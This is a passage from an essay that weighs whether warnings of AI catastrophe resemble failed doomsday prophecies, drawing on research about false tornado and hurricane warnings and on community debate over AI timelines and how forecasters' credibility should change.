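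Warnings of AI catastrophe share some features with the failed prophecies Festinger studied. A dated prediction attracts attention, the date moves, and the sense of urgency stays the same. Some believers have made large personal commitments. The LessWrong post describes people asking whether it is right to have children and saying that there is no point in saving for retirement. Festinger thought that sacrifices like these made a belief hard to give up. If AI 2027 does not come true, its supporters can also excuse the miss by saying that the warning worked.

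But the comparison fails because the forecasters treat evidence differently. The AI 2027 team paid a critic for finding its errors and graded its own predictions. As new measurements came in, in 2025 it moved its median dates later, and in 2026 it moved them earlier. A group that just postponed the end whenever it failed to arrive would only move its date later, and would have no reason to move it before it was due. Outsiders can also check many of the measurements, which was impossible with Martin's messages.

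Most of the forecasts that Todd reviewed predicted slower progress than actually occurred, so the field as a whole has not raised false alarms about the pace of AI. Critics can fairly reply that the predicted catastrophe is a separate question. But this shows only that the forecast of catastrophe is unproven, which is a weaker charge than belonging to a cult.

A stronger criticism is that AI forecasters readily revise their dates but hardly ever revise their underlying fears. None of the prominent people Obsolete interviewed in 2025 had given up those fears. Revising a date tests only the part of a view about timing, which leaves open what would count against the rest. A few people have addressed this question. One commenter on LessWrong expected growth in computing power to slow substantially by about 2030 if AI had not transformed the world by then, and suggested 2032 or 2034 as a fair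 time to reconsider.

The comparison also assumes that doomsday groups believe more strongly after a prediction fails. If Kelly is right, most of them shrink or dissolve. In that case, a community that survives a missed date either had reasons that did not depend on the date or was never one of these groups. Even a perfect psychological resemblance would not show that the community is wrong, since frightened and insular people can still be right about a danger.

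### What false alarms cost in other fields

Weather researchers have tested whether people stop heeding warnings after too many false alarms. About three in four tornado warnings in the United States are false alarms, meaning that no tornado occurs in the area warned. Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter (2009) compared tornadoes that struck between 1986 and 2004 in places with different records of false alarms. They estimated that a tornado would kill 12 to 29% more people and injure 14 to 32% more where the share of false alarms was one standard deviation higher. They controlled for factors such as storm strength and time of day, but places with many false alarms might differ in ways they did not measure.

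A survey by Joseph Trainor and colleagues (2015) found that people in counties with more false tornado alarms were less likely to take shelter, as the theory predicts. But the cause may not be simple, because people's impressions of how often warnings had been false had little relation to the actual rate, and they disagreed about what a false alarm was. Some would presumably count a tornado that passed a few miles away as a false alarm, and others as a narrow escape.

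False alarms have less effect on how people respond to hurricane warnings. In 1996, officials on the Carolina coast ordered evacuations for Hurricane Bertha and, less than two months later, Hurricane Fran. Kirstin Dow and Susan Cutter (1998) questioned residents who had lived through both, many of whom had seen little damage from the first storm. Few of them gave the earlier false alarm as a reason for staying the second time. They tended to judge each storm for themselves, based on its strength and likely path.

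Jared LeClerc and Susan Joslyn (2015) ran an experiment in which participants decided each night whether to pay for salting a town's roads, with a large penalty if the roads froze unsalted. A computer program advised them, and the researchers varied how often its advice was a false alarm. Both very high and very low rates of false alarms led to worse decisions, but lowering the rate slightly made no significant difference. When the forecast included the probability of freezing, participants followed the advice more often and made better decisions.

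There is less evidence about how failed forecasts affect trust in experts, but one courtroom experiment is relevant. Elizabeth Tenney and colleagues (2007) had people judge two witnesses, one sure of everything and the other less sure about one detail. At first people found the confident witness more credible. When both turned out to be wrong about that detail, people found the confident witness less credible than the other. Audiences may likewise trust a confident forecaster more at first, then less once a forecast fails.

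None of these results applies perfectly to AI. Residents of a town may get several tornado warnings a year and learn within an hour whether each was justified, while a forecast of AGI takes years to settle. Sheltering from a tornado takes a few minutes, but slowing AI development could cost a great deal, which gives people more reason to dismiss the warning. The last two experiments probably apply best, because they concern how a forecaster states confidence. They suggest that someone who gave 2027 a 20% chance should lose less trust than someone who sounded certain, provided the public heard the 20%.

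### The dispute over short timelines

In interviews that Obsolete conducted for MIT Technology Review in 2025, Helen Toner worried that aggressive timelines were setting up a boy-who-cried-wolf moment for people concerned about AI safety. She thought it would be unfair to stop listening to someone who had given AGI in 2027 only a 20% chance, but she still expected a serious loss of credibility, even for people who had never mentioned short timelines. In her view, the warning does not need an early date. If AGI were possible at any time in the next 30 years, she said, a lot of people should be working on it.

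Eliezer Yudkowsky, who shares the fear of AI but dislikes the forecasts, objected to the title of AI 2027. He thought it attracted attention but would damage credibility in 2027, and that some of the harm would fall on more cooperative people. He had long told people to stop trading their AI timelines like astrological signs.

Some of the damage came before any date had passed, when David Sacks and Sriram Krishnan declared the warnings refuted. Marcus has described the opposite danger, that officials will believe the forecasts. He guesses that Pete Hegseth, who heads the Pentagon, may have pressed Anthropic so hard over military uses of its AI partly because people had told Washington that the technology would decide the course of history. But a government might want surveillance tools and autonomous weapons without believing in AGI.

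The LessWrong proposal appeared in mid-2025, 31 months before January 2028. It asked the community to "pause and seriously reconsider the focus on doom" if the situation in 2028 felt basically the same as it did in mid-2025. Its author compared the idea to a stop-loss order, an instruction to sell a share if it falls to a set price. The author argued that community members might be projecting private distress onto a real problem, and that two decades of trying to frighten others into action had produced burnout and few clear successes. The author also argued that alarm is a suitable response to a house on fire, but not to one sinking into quicksand over decades.

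The first reply came from Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong. He thought that most people he knew with fairly short timelines considered 2032 to 2037 the most likely period, so about 80% of the recorded predictions would give no reason to expect anything drastic by 2028. If he was right, reaching January 2028 without anything drastic happening would be weak evidence against the views of most people the proposal asked to reconsider. Another commenter thought the advice was backwards, and that people should relax now and work harder as the danger approached. The author appears to have given up the 2028 date, judging from later comments.

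Habryka also defended the attention given to short timelines, because a danger that may come soon is the one that calls for action now. But he expected the public to conclude that people had confidently predicted early dates, and he expected bitter arguments over who had said what. He wanted someone to write scenarios about longer timelines that were as vivid as AI 2027.

The author had also wondered whether the AI 2027 team really believed in such an early date or had picked it to frighten people. Kokotajlo replied that he had honestly thought the timeline was that short. He now gave a 50% chance by the end of 2028, about a year later than he would have said a year before, and added that he was relieved to see his timelines lengthen again. His reply answers the charge of insincerity, at least for him. It also makes 2028 a fairer test of his forecast than of most others, though his forecast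 can't be far wrong if nothing has happened by the start of that year.

The proposal's main weakness is its condition, because the author admitted having no precise definition of "basically like it does today". By late 2026 AI had solved hundreds of open mathematical problems and was writing nearly all the code at some companies. In 2028, one reader could therefore say that everything had changed since 2025, while another could say that life had gone on as before and AGI was still supposedly just around the corner. One commenter predicted that both sides would consider themselves vindicated in 2028. The author did ask for the right remedy, that people write down in advance what they would expect to see if the fears had been exaggerated and what they would expect if the warnings had changed the outcome.

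Scott Alexander has argued that earlier false alarms do not show that a later warning is false. His April 2024 essay, *Desperately Trying To Fathom The Coffeepocalypse Argument*, discusses the claim that fears about AI will come to nothing because rulers' fears about the social effects of coffee did. He tried several ways of making this into a valid argument and thought that none of them worked. It is as easy to list fears that came true as fears that did not, and either list proves little unless somebody has counted both kinds.

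A group's record of false alarms should affect how much people believe its next warning. Suppose a danger has a 10% chance of being real on all the other evidence, and the group would warn about it 90% of the time if it were real. If the group would raise a false alarm only 10% of the time when the danger wasn't real, its warning raises the probability to 50%. If its record shows that it would raise a false alarm 50% of the time, the warning raises the probability to about 17%. If it would warn 90% of the time whether or not the danger was real, the probability stays at 10%.

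False alarms can make a group's warnings worthless as evidence, but they don't justify estimating the danger to be lower than the other evidence supports. A reader who stops trusting the AI 2027 team in 2028 would still have to consider METR's measurements and the AI companies' own results, which don't depend on how well anyone predicted dates.
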